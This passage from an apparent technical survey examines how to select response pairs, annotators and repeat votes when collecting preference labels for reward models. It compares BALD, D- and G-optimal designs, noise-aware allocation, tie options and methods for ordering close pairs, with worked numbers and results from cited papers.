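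Separating the two kinds of uncertainty may also make little difference in simple models. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, compared the two approaches on eight small datasets, using another measure of epistemic uncertainty based on how well each possible model fits the data. Selecting by that measure beat ordinary uncertainty sampling for decision trees and for a method that predicts from nearby examples. The two did about equally well for logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear Bradley–Terry model. Nguyen et al. attribute this to a linear model having so few ways to fit the data that its epistemic uncertainty soon disappears. However, their datasets had at most 41 features, and a reward model with 4,096 features could stay uncertain for much longer.

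### When the rule still selects close pairs

BALD avoids pairs that the model confidently predicts to be ties, but it can still select many close pairs. Early in training, a predicted tie often has a very uncertain gap, and a label on it may reveal that one response is much better. Pairs that involve trade-offs also score highly while the model's estimate of how annotators weigh the features is uncertain. When two pairs have equally uncertain gaps, the factor σ′(Δ) gives the closer one a higher score. Near-duplicates usually score low because the ensemble members make similar predictions about them.

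Each label lowers a pair's BALD score, whether or not the pair is a known tie. If each pair tests a different feature, the gap cancels out of the score, as it does for the D-criterion, and a pair with n labels scores about 0.72/n bits whether it is close or wide. BALD therefore favours close pairs only when wider pairs test the same features.

The BALD score measures the information a label would provide if the model were correct, which may be more than the label actually provides. After 100 labels on a tie, a Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap with a standard error of 0.2. If annotators can't perceive gaps of up to 0.5, they would also split evenly on a pair with a gap of 0.4. The model would then estimate a gap near zero, and BALD would lower the pair's score as if the labels had shown it to be a tie.

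## Designs that estimate the noise of each pair, repeat labels or choose the annotator

If a selection rule assumes Bradley–Terry noise, it overestimates the value of labelling pairs on which people choose more randomly than the model predicts. Developers can estimate how noisy each kind of pair is and adjust the design accordingly. They can also choose who labels each pair, ask more than once, or let annotators say they have no preference.

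### Dividing by the noise variance

The theory is simplest for measurements on a continuous scale, as if annotators could report the reward gap itself plus a random error. If the error on pair i has variance vᵢ and the design takes nᵢ measurements of it, the information matrix is

I = Σᵢ nᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ / vᵢ.

A measurement with four times the variance therefore counts a quarter as much. A noise-aware design will often still label noisy pairs, because they can be the only source of information about a feature. Suppose one pair has feature difference (1, 0) and variance 1, and another has (0, 1) and variance 4. Only the noisy pair differs in the second feature, so that feature's weight can't be estimated without it. The table shows how three criteria split n labels between the two pairs, with the variances in units of 1/n.

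| Criterion | Quiet pair : noisy pair | Variance of the first weight | Variance of the second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-criterion | 1 : 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Smallest total variance | 1 : 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| G-criterion | 1 : 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The determinant of the information matrix is n₁n₂/4. The noise only divides it by a constant, so the D-criterion still splits the labels evenly between the two pairs. Minimising the total variance allocates labels in proportion to each pair's noise standard deviation, and the G-criterion allocates them in proportion to its noise variance. None of these criteria gives the noisier pair less than half of the labels. The theorem that D-optimal designs also minimise the largest prediction variance doesn't apply here, because it assumes equal noise.

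If we add a third pair that also has feature difference (0, 1) but a variance of only 1, one label on it is worth four on the noisy pair. All three criteria then give the noisy pair no labels and split them equally between the two quiet pairs, so both variances are 2/n. The substitute can also point in a different direction. If the third pair is (1, 1) with variance 1, the D-criterion still gives the noisy pair no labels, and the variance of the second weight falls from 8/n to 4/n. But if the substitute is half as long, (0, 0.5), with variance 1, a label on it is only as informative as one on the noisy pair. Knowing the noise therefore moves labels away from a noisy pair only if quieter pairs can provide the same information.

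In *Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance*, Weltz, Fiez and colleagues (2023) give an example of finding the best of three items. The items have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (cos 0.5, sin 0.5), and only the first feature affects the reward, so the first item is best and the third is a close second. If all measurements are equally noisy, the best way to tell which of those two is better is to make about 80% of the measurements on the second item, which shows how little the second feature matters. If the second item has a noise variance of 20 and the others have 1, it is better to measure the first and third items equally often and ignore the second.

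### Estimating the variances before designing

In practice nobody knows the variances in advance. Weltz and colleagues assume that a measurement with features x has noise variance xᵀΣx, where Σ is an unknown matrix, and that the largest and smallest possible values of this variance are known.

1. Spend half of a preliminary budget on a G-optimal design that treats all measurements as equally noisy, and estimate θ by least squares.
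2. Spend the other half on new measurements chosen to determine Σ. Subtract the predicted value from each one and square the difference. These squares average roughly the noise variance, so regressing them on products of features gives an estimate of Σ.
3. Use the estimated variances to design the main experiment, dividing each xxᵀ by its variance. Choose the measurements that best separate the items that could still be the best.
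4. Estimate θ again, giving noisy measurements less weight. Drop every item that falls short of another by more than a tolerance, halve the tolerance and return to step 3.

Using separate measurements in the first two steps keeps the errors in θ independent of the noise in step 2. The preliminary phase has to be long enough to estimate every variance to within 50% of its true value.

A method that ignores differences in noise has to treat every measurement as if it had the largest variance. This can multiply the number of measurements it needs by κ, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Weltz and colleagues prove that their method needs nearly as few measurements as one that knew the variances, plus extra measurements to learn them. The number of extra measurements is proportional to κ²d², where d is the number of features. With 10 features, κ²d² is 1,600 for κ = 4 and 40,000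 for κ = 20, before constants and logarithms. In a small labelling project, the preliminary phase that estimates the variances may therefore use more measurements than it saves.

In simulations, the method estimated variances more accurately than uniform sampling or treating each item separately. In all three test problems, it also found the best item with fewer measurements than the version that ignored differences in noise. One problem imitated an experiment on web page layouts, where the effect of one page element was much noisier than the others. Accounting for the noise moved measurements towards that element, as the G-criterion did in the example above. In another problem, many measurements could separate the two leading items, and the method used the less noisy ones. The simulated noise always had the form that the method assumes.

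*Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that low-noise measurements help more than earlier bounds implied, because the error depends on the average of 1/variance rather than the average variance. If half of the measurements have variance 1 and the other half 0.01, the average variance is about 0.5, but the measurements are as informative as if all of them had variance 0.02. The result requires a fixed set of options, so it fits a fixed pool of response pairs but not one that changes with the language model. It also assumes that the learner sees the variance of each measurement, which a preference label does not include.

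### Why the method fails for binary labels

Step 2 fails for preference labels because the variance of a binary label, p(1 − p), depends only on its probability. When a pair's predicted probability is 0.5, the squared difference between the label and the prediction is 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1, so it is the same for a careful annotator as for a coin flip. A share of labels further from 50% is more informative but, as shown earlier, can't separate the gap from the noise scale.

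For binary labels, the right counterpart to the noise variance is 1/w(Δ), where w(Δ) is the information in one label about the gap. At a tie, 1/w(Δ) is 4 for a noise scale of 1 and 16 for a noise scale of 2, so the allocation example above also describes two ties, one with twice the noise scale of the other. Dividing by the variance of the label would also be a mistake. That variance is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so dividing by it would treat the wide pair as 5.5 times as informative as the tie, when under Bradley–Terry the reverse is true. The calculation would ignore how slowly the probability changes with the gap when one response almost always wins.

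The size of reward models is another obstacle. With 4,096 features, Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries, far more than 50,000 labels could determine. A realistic version would sort pairs into a few groups, such as topics, and estimate one noise scale per group along with the rewards. Each group would need pairs with gaps wide enough to estimate that scale.

### Selection under a cap on label noise

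Another approach is to refuse labels that are likely to be wrong. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* assumes that the chance of a wrong label rises with the entropy of the model's prediction and falls with the accuracy of the labeller. One version sets it to

entropy × (1 − accuracy),

with entropy in natural units. The method goes down the list of items from most to least uncertain. It gives the most accurate labeller the most uncertain items whose predicted error is below a cap, up to that labeller's capacity, then continues down the list with the next most accurate labeller. Every item gets one label.

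With a cap of 0.2, a labeller with 80% accuracy can take any binary item. One with 60% accuracy can only take items with an entropy below 0.5, where the model already gives one answer at least an 80% chance. For a response pair, this corresponds to a predicted gap of at least 1.4. Close pairs therefore go only to the most accurate labellers, and stay unlabelled if no labeller is accurate enough.

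In the main experiments, this method did far better than seven alternatives on some datasets. On a small heart disease dataset, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.78, and the next best method's was 0.40. Entropy selection with randomly assigned labellers did worse than random selection on four of the five datasets. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its predicted error reached 0.2, and the method's cap on predicted error was also 0.2, so the method received almost no wrong labels. The paper acknowledges that this weakens the comparison.

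A test with crowdworkers' labels was less favourable to the capped method. Forty-four workers had assigned music clips to ten genres, with an average accuracy of 73%. Entropy selection with the best available labeller but no cap scored 0.690, slightly above the capped method at 0.682. With random labellers, entropy selection scored 0.671 and random selection 0.650. Choosing the best available labeller helped, but the cap did not. This test was also partly simulated, because the workers had labelled less than 10% of the possible combinations of worker and clip, and a fitted noise model supplied the missing answers.

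A noise cap is risky for preference data because it requires a definition of a wrong label, and a near-tie, unlike the genre of a music clip, has no answer that every careful person would give. If every label for the lower-reward response counts as wrong, a cap of 20% excludes all pairs with gaps below 1.4, even when annotators follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. That would remove the trade-off pair, which was the most informative in the earlier four-pair example. A cap on the flip rate would be more sensible, but developers would have to estimate that rate from something other than disagreement on close pairs.

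### Choosing the annotator

If annotator j prefers the first response with probability σ(βⱼΔ), a label from that annotator provides βⱼ²σ′(βⱼΔ) units of information about the gap Δ. The value of a careful annotator, one with a large βⱼ, therefore depends on the pair.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
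| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

On a tie, one label from the annotator with β = 2 gives as much information about the gap as four from the annotator with β = 1. Above a gap of about 1.7, a label from the less careful annotator (β = 1) is more informative, because that person's occasional mistakes help to measure the gap. The mistakes help only if the analyst knows how often that person errs at each gap.

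*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the annotator with the largest β is not always the most informative, and concludes that questions about law should not go only to lawyers. Under the formula, though, information at a tie rises with β², so the most careful annotator available is always the best choice for close pairs. The argument for including other annotators depends on the gap between the responses being wide, or on those annotators having different preferences, which the model does not represent.

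The method chooses the pair and the annotator together. It scores every combination by

β²σ′(βθ̂ᵀz) · zᵀH⁻¹z,

where H is the information matrix of the labels so far, and takes the highest score. Each annotator has a separate β for each topic. In a simulation with 20 annotators, 10,000 candidate pairs and 1,000 labels, the error in the reward weights was 3.30 with random choices of both, 2.16 when only the annotator was chosen, 1.48 when only the pair was chosen and 1.25 when both were. With labels bought in batches of 50, choosing the annotator as well as the pair reduced the error only from 1.34 to 1.29.

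On PRISM, the researchers sorted annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics. Each learned reward model then picked the best of two to four responses to each prompt. The average scores that people had given the picked responses were close across the reward models.

| What the method chose | Average human score, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and annotator group | 69.7 | 69.8 |
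| Annotator group only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pair only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the pair and the annotator did best each time, but choosing only the pair did slightly worse than random selection. This fits the concern that a design that chooses only the pairs collects labels from people who can't judge them well, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

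These gains depend on knowing β. An earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), takes each annotator's β as given and draws the pairs at random. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a procedure for estimating β and lets annotators have different prices. The PRISM experiment estimated β and the reward weights together, but fixed β at 1 for all 14 groups on one topic. This assumes that the groups are equally careful on that topic, although fixing a single value would have been enough to set the scale.

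Errors in β seem to do limited harm to selection. In the paper's simulations, adding random positive amounts to the β values used for selection hardly changed the results. But that test may not cover a consistent error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that selection was noticeably worse when a default β understated how carefully people made comparisons.

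Near-ties are a poor way to find careful annotators because their labels give little information about the noise scale. Even when the gaps are known, estimating a β of 1 to within about 20% (one standard error) takes about 2,500 labels at a gap of 0.2, compared with about 57 at a gap of 2.4. A developer could therefore measure each annotator's noise on moderately easy pairs and use the results to choose who labels the close ones. This assumes that annotators who are careful on easy pairs are also careful on hard ones, which is plausible but worth checking.

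The choice of annotator also depends on price. By the table above, an annotator with β = 2 is worth up to four times the pay of one with β = 1 when the pair is tied, about twice as much when the gap is 1, and less than the β = 1 annotator's pay when the gap is 2. Expensive specialists are therefore best used on close pairs, provided they see differences that others miss.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a related rule for combining cheap AI ratings with expensive human ones to estimate the average human rating as accurately as possible on a fixed budget. The best policy is to buy a human rating with probability proportional to the square root of the AI rater's expected squared error, and always to buy one when that error is above a threshold. Below the threshold, items with four times the expected squared error get twice as many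 human ratings, the same 1 : 2 split as in the total variance row of the first table. If the AI rater is too inaccurate, the best policy is to buy human ratings for every item.

This policy would send many near-ties to human annotators, because even a perfect prediction of 50% has a large squared error against a single human vote. That makes sense for estimating an average vote, since only human labels can reveal a bias in the AI rater. For learning rewards, it would repeat the mistake of entropy selection, which treats randomness in the label as something to learn.

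### What repeated votes are worth

Asking several people about the same pair and taking the majority is an obvious remedy for noisy labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes one annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of a population, and with enough draws the majority will match the population's. If a single vote favours the better response with probability p, the majority of three independent votes does so with probability

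p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Reward gap | One vote | Majority of three | Votes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 57.5% | about 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | about 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 3 |

Three votes barely improve the label on a near-tie. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect preference data, puts the cost of annotating one pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those rates, collecting 270 votes to find out which of two almost equally good responses is slightly better would cost $27 to $189 and take 45 minutes to 22.5 hours.

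Repeating labels is much better at removing careless errors. If everyone would choose the same response but 10% of recorded labels are flipped, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five less than 1%.

Reducing the votes to a majority also discards information. Three separate labels on an exact tie carry 0.75 units of information about the gap, but their majority carries 0.56 because 2–1 and 3–0 votes count the same. The majority is also 1.5 times as sensitive to small gaps as a single vote, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority votes would overestimate those gaps by a factor of 1.5. Fitting the model to the individual votes avoids both problems.

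In a perfectly linear reward model, three labels on one pair give the same information as one label on each of three similar pairs. Real pairs, however, have peculiarities that the features miss. Suppose these shift the reward gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. For close pairs with m labels each and n labels in total, the variance of the average gap is then roughly (4 + 0.25m)/n. For a fixed n, moving from one label per pair to three raises the variance by only 12% and makes it possible to measure agreement. Collecting 270 labels per pair would raise it to about 17 times its one-label value.

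Researchers can't determine from existing data how much repeated labelling helps, because many datasets have only one label per pair. Zhao and Jun note that each pair in the data they used has one fixed label, so selecting a pair again can't produce a new label.

The arithmetic above assumes independent votes, which fails when annotators share a bias. In the earlier length example, 70% of annotators chose the longer of two equally good responses. A majority vote of three annotators would choose it 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven would choose it 92% of the time. Training on three-vote majorities for close pairs would raise the length weight from 0.85 to 1.29. More votes would make the labels look cleaner while strengthening the preference for length.

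### Asking again about suspicious labels

A developer can repeat only the labels that look wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) reserves 20% of the budget for asking the same annotator again. The method targets examples that are close to the boundary between classes or whose labels conflict with those of similar examples, and it allows up to three repeats.

They tested it on four image datasets with simulated errors. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy on handwritten digits reached 95%, compared with 88% when they randomly chose which labels to repeat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 47% and 43%. The advantage was small when 10% of labels were wrong. In a harder test, where the errors confused similar digits such as 1 and 7, the method reached 85% accuracy, compared with 70% when the whole budget went to new images. Another re-labelling method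 reached 84%.

In their mathematical argument, Forhad and Shi assume that errors in repeated labels are independent. This is reasonable for accidental slips but not for consistent errors. A person who consistently misreads a certain 7 as a 1 will repeat the mistake, as will someone who chooses a response because it is longer.

For preference labels, the method would be most useful on pairs with wide gaps. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry, 10% of labels are flipped, and the model's estimates are accurate. At a gap of 3, about 69% of the labels that contradict the model are flips, and the rest are ordinary disagreement. At a gap of 0.2, only 12% are flips.

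Re-asking can badly distort the labels on close pairs if the new label replaces the old one. Suppose the true gap is 0.2, there are no flips, and the developer asks once more whenever a label contradicts the model. If the model favours the better response, that response's recorded share rises from 55% to 55% + 45% × 55%, or about 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. If the model favours the worse response, the worse response gets about 70% of the recorded labels. Either way, the near-tie becomes strong evidence for what the model already predicted. Keeping both labels prevents this, because the better response's pooled share then stays at 55% on average.

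### Offering a "no preference" option

Annotators who see no difference between two responses can record a tie if the labelling tool allows it. Collecting ties is of little use if developers then leave them out, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when testing its models.

A common approach is to count a tie as half a label for each response. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), for example, simulated users give a label of 0.5 when two options have nearly equal value, and no label when both are too poor to be worth comparing. In ordinary labelling, "equally good" and "I can't judge this" would be separate buttons, because only the first gives the developer information about the reward gap.

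Half-labels are simple, but they distort the gaps. The table shows the gap a Bradley–Terry model would learn from labels on a single pair, assuming that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's tie model and that equally good responses tie half the time.

| True gap | Ties discarded | Ties counted as half-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 |

A model with an explicit probability for ties would recover the true gaps, if annotators really behave this way.

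"No preference" votes also quickly identify pairs that need no more labels. With the same annotators, two such votes are about 19 times as likely on an exact tie as on a pair with a gap of 3. Without the "no preference" option, the closest equivalent is one vote for each response, which is about 5.5 times as likely on the exact tie if annotators follow Bradley–Terry, and less than four times as likely if they toss a coin when undecided. Two "no preference" votes can't distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, but they justify spending the remaining budget on other pairs if the developer only wants to find large differences.

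A tie option also distinguishes two kinds of pair that would both split votes about evenly under forced choice. Near-duplicates should produce many ties, while a pair that divides people with opposite tastes should produce few ties and about as many votes for one response as for the other.

The main risk is that annotators will press the tie button to save effort. Mixing in some pairs with an obvious winner helps detect this, since the annotators in the table would declare a tie on only 11% of pairs with a gap of 3. Annotators may also declare a tie when they have a weak preference, and a "slightly better" option next to the tie button lets them record it.

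Annotators will differ on where "about the same" ends and "slightly better" begins, but this may matter little. When Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted graded training labels by shifting them between levels, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without corruption. Replacing all the labels with random ones reduced accuracy to 53.2%. The shifts were simulated, so the test doesn't show how people use the middle of the scale when two responses are nearly the same.

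## When close pairs are worth labelling and when wide gaps serve better

A tie button, a second vote or a specialist can improve the label on a close pair, but whether that label is worth its price depends on what the developer will use it for. A developer who needs every pair ordered correctly has to resolve the close ones, which can take hundreds of labels each, while one who needs a single good response out of hundreds can leave most near-ties unresolved. For training a language model, the most useful pairs may be those in which one response is so much better that the developer can label the pair without paying anyone to judge it.

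### Getting every pair in the right order

Zhao and Jun set the demanding goal of a reward model that, with high probability, gives the better response the higher score in every pair in the pool. In their example, a reward model can score the best of three responses to a prompt highest and still put the other two in the wrong order. A measure based only on the best response would miss this mistake.

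For this goal, a wide confidence interval does no harm if it lies entirely on one side of zero. An interval from 1 to 5 for the reward gap settles the order of a pair. An interval from −0.1 to 0.3 does not, even though it is a tenth as wide. The widest-interval rule would still choose the first pair. Zhao and Jun's simpler method instead chooses the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |θ̂ᵀz|,

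where D(z) is half the width of the interval. This is how far each end of the interval would have to move inwards before the interval excluded zero. A negative value means that the order is already clear.

The rule needs both terms. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 1, but the first few labels put the estimate at −0.5. Smallest-gap selection will skip this pair as long as others have estimates nearer zero, so the wrong order may survive. But the interval is still wide, so the combined score selects the pair for more labelling. With D(z) set at two standard errors, the rule ranks the four earlier example pairs in the same order as BALD: trade-off, walkover, clear win, near-duplicate.

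Even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, it takes many labels to tell which response in a close pair is better. A pair with gap Δ needs about 4/(σ′(Δ)Δ²) labels before its estimated gap is two standard errors from zero.

| True gap | Labels needed to settle the order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

Near a tie, σ′(Δ) hardly changes, so halving the gap multiplies the cost by four.

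Zhao and Jun work this out for the earlier case of d pairs that each test a different feature, where every gap is 1 except the last, ε. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels fairly evenly, so it keeps labelling the easy pairs until the closest one has a clear order, and its total grows in proportion to d/ε². Their method stops labelling a pair once the order is clear, so its total grows as d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. With 100 pairs and a last gap of 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs about 203,000 labels under the two-standard-error standard, and their method needs about 3,600.

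#### Settling a close pair without labelling it

The pairs in that example share no features, so only labels on the close pair can reveal its order. When pairs do share features, labelling a wider pair can often reveal the close pair's order with fewer labels. The near-duplicate with feature difference (0.1, 0) has a gap of 0.1 and would take 1,600 labels if labelled directly. A pair with feature difference (1, 0) has a gap of 1, and 20 labels on it are enough to show that accuracy has a positive weight, which gives the order of both pairs. Lengthening z multiplies the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so the order of a near-duplicate is no harder to learn than the order of a longer pair in the same direction. The pairs that need many labels are trade-offs, where the gap is small because two large differences nearly cancel.

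This reasoning depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the features miss a wrong digit in one of two similar responses, labels on other pairs can't reveal which response is better.

Zhao and Jun's other algorithm can use such shortcuts, because it separates the pairs that need an order from the pairs that receive labels. It looks for the design that minimises the largest ratio of standard error to gap, over all pairs. The true gaps are unknown, so it works in rounds:

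1. Label a first batch with a G-optimal design and fit the reward model.
2. Choose the proportions of labels that most reduce the largest standard error among the unsettled pairs. Buy enough labels to bring the error below a tolerance.
3. Refit the model, remove every pair whose estimated gap exceeds the tolerance, halve the tolerance and return to step 2.
4. When no pairs remain, buy a new label for every label collected in step 2, on the same pairs, and fit the final model to the new labels.

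The last step doubles the cost of the main rounds. The confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels used in the fit, but the labels from step 2 influenced which pairs were chosen next.

The leading term of the bound on how many labels this algorithm needs is close to the theoretical minimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most 1.2 times the minimum if no gap exceeds 2, and at most 7 times if no gap exceeds 4. The rest of the bound is much less practical. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features and gaps of up to 1, the formula for step 1 gives over 6 million labels at a 5% risk of failure, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in their simulation of such a pool.

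#### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee requires the assumed choice curve to be correct and every gap to be nonzero. If the pool contains an exact tie, the algorithm never finishes, because more labels only narrow an interval centred on zero. The simpler method has a fixed budget, but once the other pairs are settled, it uses whatever is left on the tie. A developer could avoid this by treating gaps below some threshold, such as 0.2, as ties.

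A bias on close pairs is harder to notice than a tie. In the earlier length example, 70% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses. The model fits this preference as a gap of 0.85, and about 27 labels are enough to rank the longer response higher with confidence. The algorithm then stops collecting labels for the pair, even though neither response is better.

#### Experiments

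Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. It predicted held-out labels better than five other rules, including random selection, uncertainty sampling, the D-criterion and the widest-interval rule. The method's theory requires near-ties to be labelled repeatedly until the order is clear, but this was impossible here because each pair had a single fixed label.

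Ordering close pairs correctly also adds little to measured accuracy. At a gap of 0.2, a model with the right order matches 55% of human labels and a model with the wrong order matches 45%. At a gap of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. The gains in accuracy may therefore come mostly from pairs with wider gaps.

In the simulated pool described earlier, the algorithm that works in rounds had settled the order of more pairs than any other rule after about 10,000 labels and after 20,000. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded the half-width of its interval. Zhao and Jun designed the algorithm to meet almost exactly that condition as fast as possible, so the comparison favours it.

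### What close decisions reveal

Another argument for hard choices comes from research based on observing people's decisions instead of asking for labels. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers. If a test shows with certainty that a traveller is healthy, every official will let the traveller go, so we learn nothing about the official's values from the decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials who care more about public health will choose differently from those who care more about freedom of movement.

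In their model, the official quarantines a traveller whenever the probability of infection is at least c. The value of c reveals how the official weighs the two possible mistakes. With c = 0.2, failing to quarantine an infected traveller is four times as bad as quarantining a healthy one. An analyst who knows the probability of infection in each case can estimate c by finding where the decisions switch. To find it to within ε, with a risk of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

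log(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

At the threshold, the official is indifferent between the two options, so this is another form of trade-off pair. As with labels on exact ties, the decisions reveal the ratio between the two costs but not their overall size. The argument therefore supports asking about difficult trade-offs but gives no reason to label near-duplicates.

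It also has limited relevance to noisy labels. The official is uncertain whether a traveller is infected but applies the threshold consistently. With c = 0.2, the official always quarantines a traveller with a 21% chance of infection and never quarantines one with a 19% chance. The error in estimating c can then shrink in inverse proportion to the number of decisions. When choices near the threshold are partly random, as in preference labelling, the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

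Laidlaw and Russell allow for some systematic mistakes, such as an emergency doctor ignoring part of a patient's record. If the analyst knows which information the doctor uses, they can still find c with about as many decisions. If they don't know, the number of decisions needed for the guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

#### The price of resolving small gaps

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, used simulations of assistive robots to measure how much of a labelling budget goes on pairs with small gaps. Each simulated user tried a new robot setting and compared it with the previous one. The learner had to predict both how a setting would affect the user's body and which effects the user preferred.

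Their selection rule, called Boundary Lookahead, considers settings that the user might find about as good as the current one. It picks the trial that should most reduce the average BALD score of those comparisons, after the learner has updated both kinds of prediction. With 30 simulated users, the learner needed the following numbers of comparisons to get 90% of preferences right:

| Selection rule | Comparisons needed |
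|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Mutual information (BALD) | 563 |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 |

The test pairs came in equal numbers from four ranges of true reward gap, and half had gaps below 0.08. (These gaps are not in the Bradley–Terry units used elsewhere, so 0.08 here does not mean a 52 to 48 split.) When the test included only gaps of 0.08 or more, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 comparisons. Most of the 413 comparisons therefore went towards ordering the closer pairs. At two minutes each, the extra comparisons would take a person about 12 hours.

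Boundary Lookahead had its largest advantage on pairs with small gaps, while the mutual-information rule did worse than random selection on pairs with the widest gaps. But when the learner could choose among all settings, ordering close pairs more accurately did not lead to a better robot. After 1,000 comparisons, the settings chosen using Boundary Lookahead were about as good as those chosen using the mutual-information rule. Boundary Lookahead did better when Park and Collins limited the available settings in 210 different ways, because a preference between two mediocre settings matters when the best ones are unavailable.

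Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on real people. They note that a realistic accuracy target would have to account for how reliably people judge such differences. If users can't feel the smallest ones, the extra 363 comparisons would be largely wasted.

### Ranking responses and picking the best

Developers often use a reward model to choose the best of N responses, which needs far fewer correct orderings than a full ranking. A set of 500 responses has 124,750 pairs, but only 499 include the best response. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 500 is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean and the second best about 2.7. Choosing the second best instead of the best loses only a tenth of the gain over a random choice. With 8 responses, the averages are 1.4 and 0.9, so the same mistake loses about 40%.

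Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on both tasks. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets and responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. They then tested how well the newly trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and how good its top choice was.

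The two weighted versions of the D-criterion, only one of which takes earlier labels into account, did best on both tasks and varied least between runs. Entropy selection, which picks the closest pairs regardless of their features, did worse. Smaller batches helped the D-criterion rules, presumably because the estimated gaps were more up to date.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which made every rule more efficient and improved entropy selection the most. They don't explain why, but it is probably because entropy selection then picks fewer near-duplicates. Two responses to the same prompt with almost equal rewards are often similar in content, while responses to different prompts can have equal rewards and very different features. Entropy selection would then also find more pairs like the trade-offs.

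People probably could not supply such labels. A reward model can score a poem and a tax explanation on one scale, but an annotator might have no clear sense of which answer is better. The experiment also leaves out human error on close pairs, which would probably hurt entropy selection more than the D-criterion.

Zhao and Jun ran a smaller test with 8 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained the reward models on human labels and used two larger reward models to score the responses those models picked. Selecting by width minus gap gave better picks than all five other rules at all three labelling budgets. Its advantage over the D-criterion was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Giving close pairs more weight may therefore add little to the D-criterion when the aim is to find a good response.

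### Training a language model

Putting a close pair in the wrong order costs little reward, because the two responses are almost equally good. Suppose 11 Bradley–Terry annotators vote on a pair and the developer uses the response that the majority prefers:

| Reward gap | Chance that the majority picks the worse response | Average reward lost | Reward saved compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
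| 0.2 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Collecting 11 votes on the pair with a gap of 1 saves about 17 times as much reward as collecting 11 votes on the pair with a gap of 0.2, assuming the developer starts with no idea which response is better. If the reward model already orders the wide pairs correctly, labelling them saves no reward.

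Getting the order of two responses right matters even less under the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, because fine-tuning then shifts their probabilities according to the size of the estimated reward gap instead of always choosing the response with the higher reward. For example, if the original model produces two responses equally often, the true gap is 0.1 and the penalty has strength 1, an estimated gap of −0.1 lowers the training objective by 0.005. An estimate of 0.3 lowers it by the same amount, even though it keeps the right order. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the losses are 0.046 and 0.017, so order matters more when the model is free to move further.

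#### A design based on the trained model

Han and colleagues turn this idea into a design for DPO. They prove that the expected loss after n labels is, up to constant factors, at least

tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

and that DPO's own loss is at most a constant times this quantity. Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, so it describes which feature differences the labels cover. I describes how much the features vary among the responses that the trained model would produce. The best design makes the trace as small as possible by measuring the features that affect the model's behaviour most.

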